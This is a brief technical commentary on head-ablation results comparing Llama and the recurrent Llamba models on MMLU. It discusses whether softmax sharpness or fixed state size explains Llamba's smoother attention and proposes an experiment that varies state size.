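When Bick and colleagues switched off the 30 heads most important for a key-value test in complete 8-billion-parameter models, Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.1% to 38.7%, but Llamba's fell only from 60.7% to 58.1%. They conclude that Llamba spreads retrieval over many weak heads that can stand in for one another. The 3-billion-parameter Llamba fits this explanation less well. Its score fell from 52.5% to 42.6% after losing only ten heads, a larger relative drop than in either Llama model they tested.

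It's debatable whether overly smooth attention is a separate cause from capacity. Bick and colleagues ultimately trace it to the fixed-size state. But an MMLU question has only four options, and Transformer attention could be sharper partly because its softmax exaggerates differences between matches. Suppose the correct summary matches the query with a strength of 1 and a neighbouring token matches with 0.25. A recurrent layer, ignoring decay, gives the correct summary four times the weight of its neighbour. A Transformer that multiplies the same scores by 10 before applying the softmax gives it about 1,800 times the weight.

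A larger state could still help, because it has more room for different tokens to have distinct addresses. To measure how much the smoothness depends on size, one could train recurrent models that differ only in state size and test them on questions with the same four options. If the weights stayed just as smooth in a much larger state, the cause would more likely be how the layer compares tokens than a lack of space.
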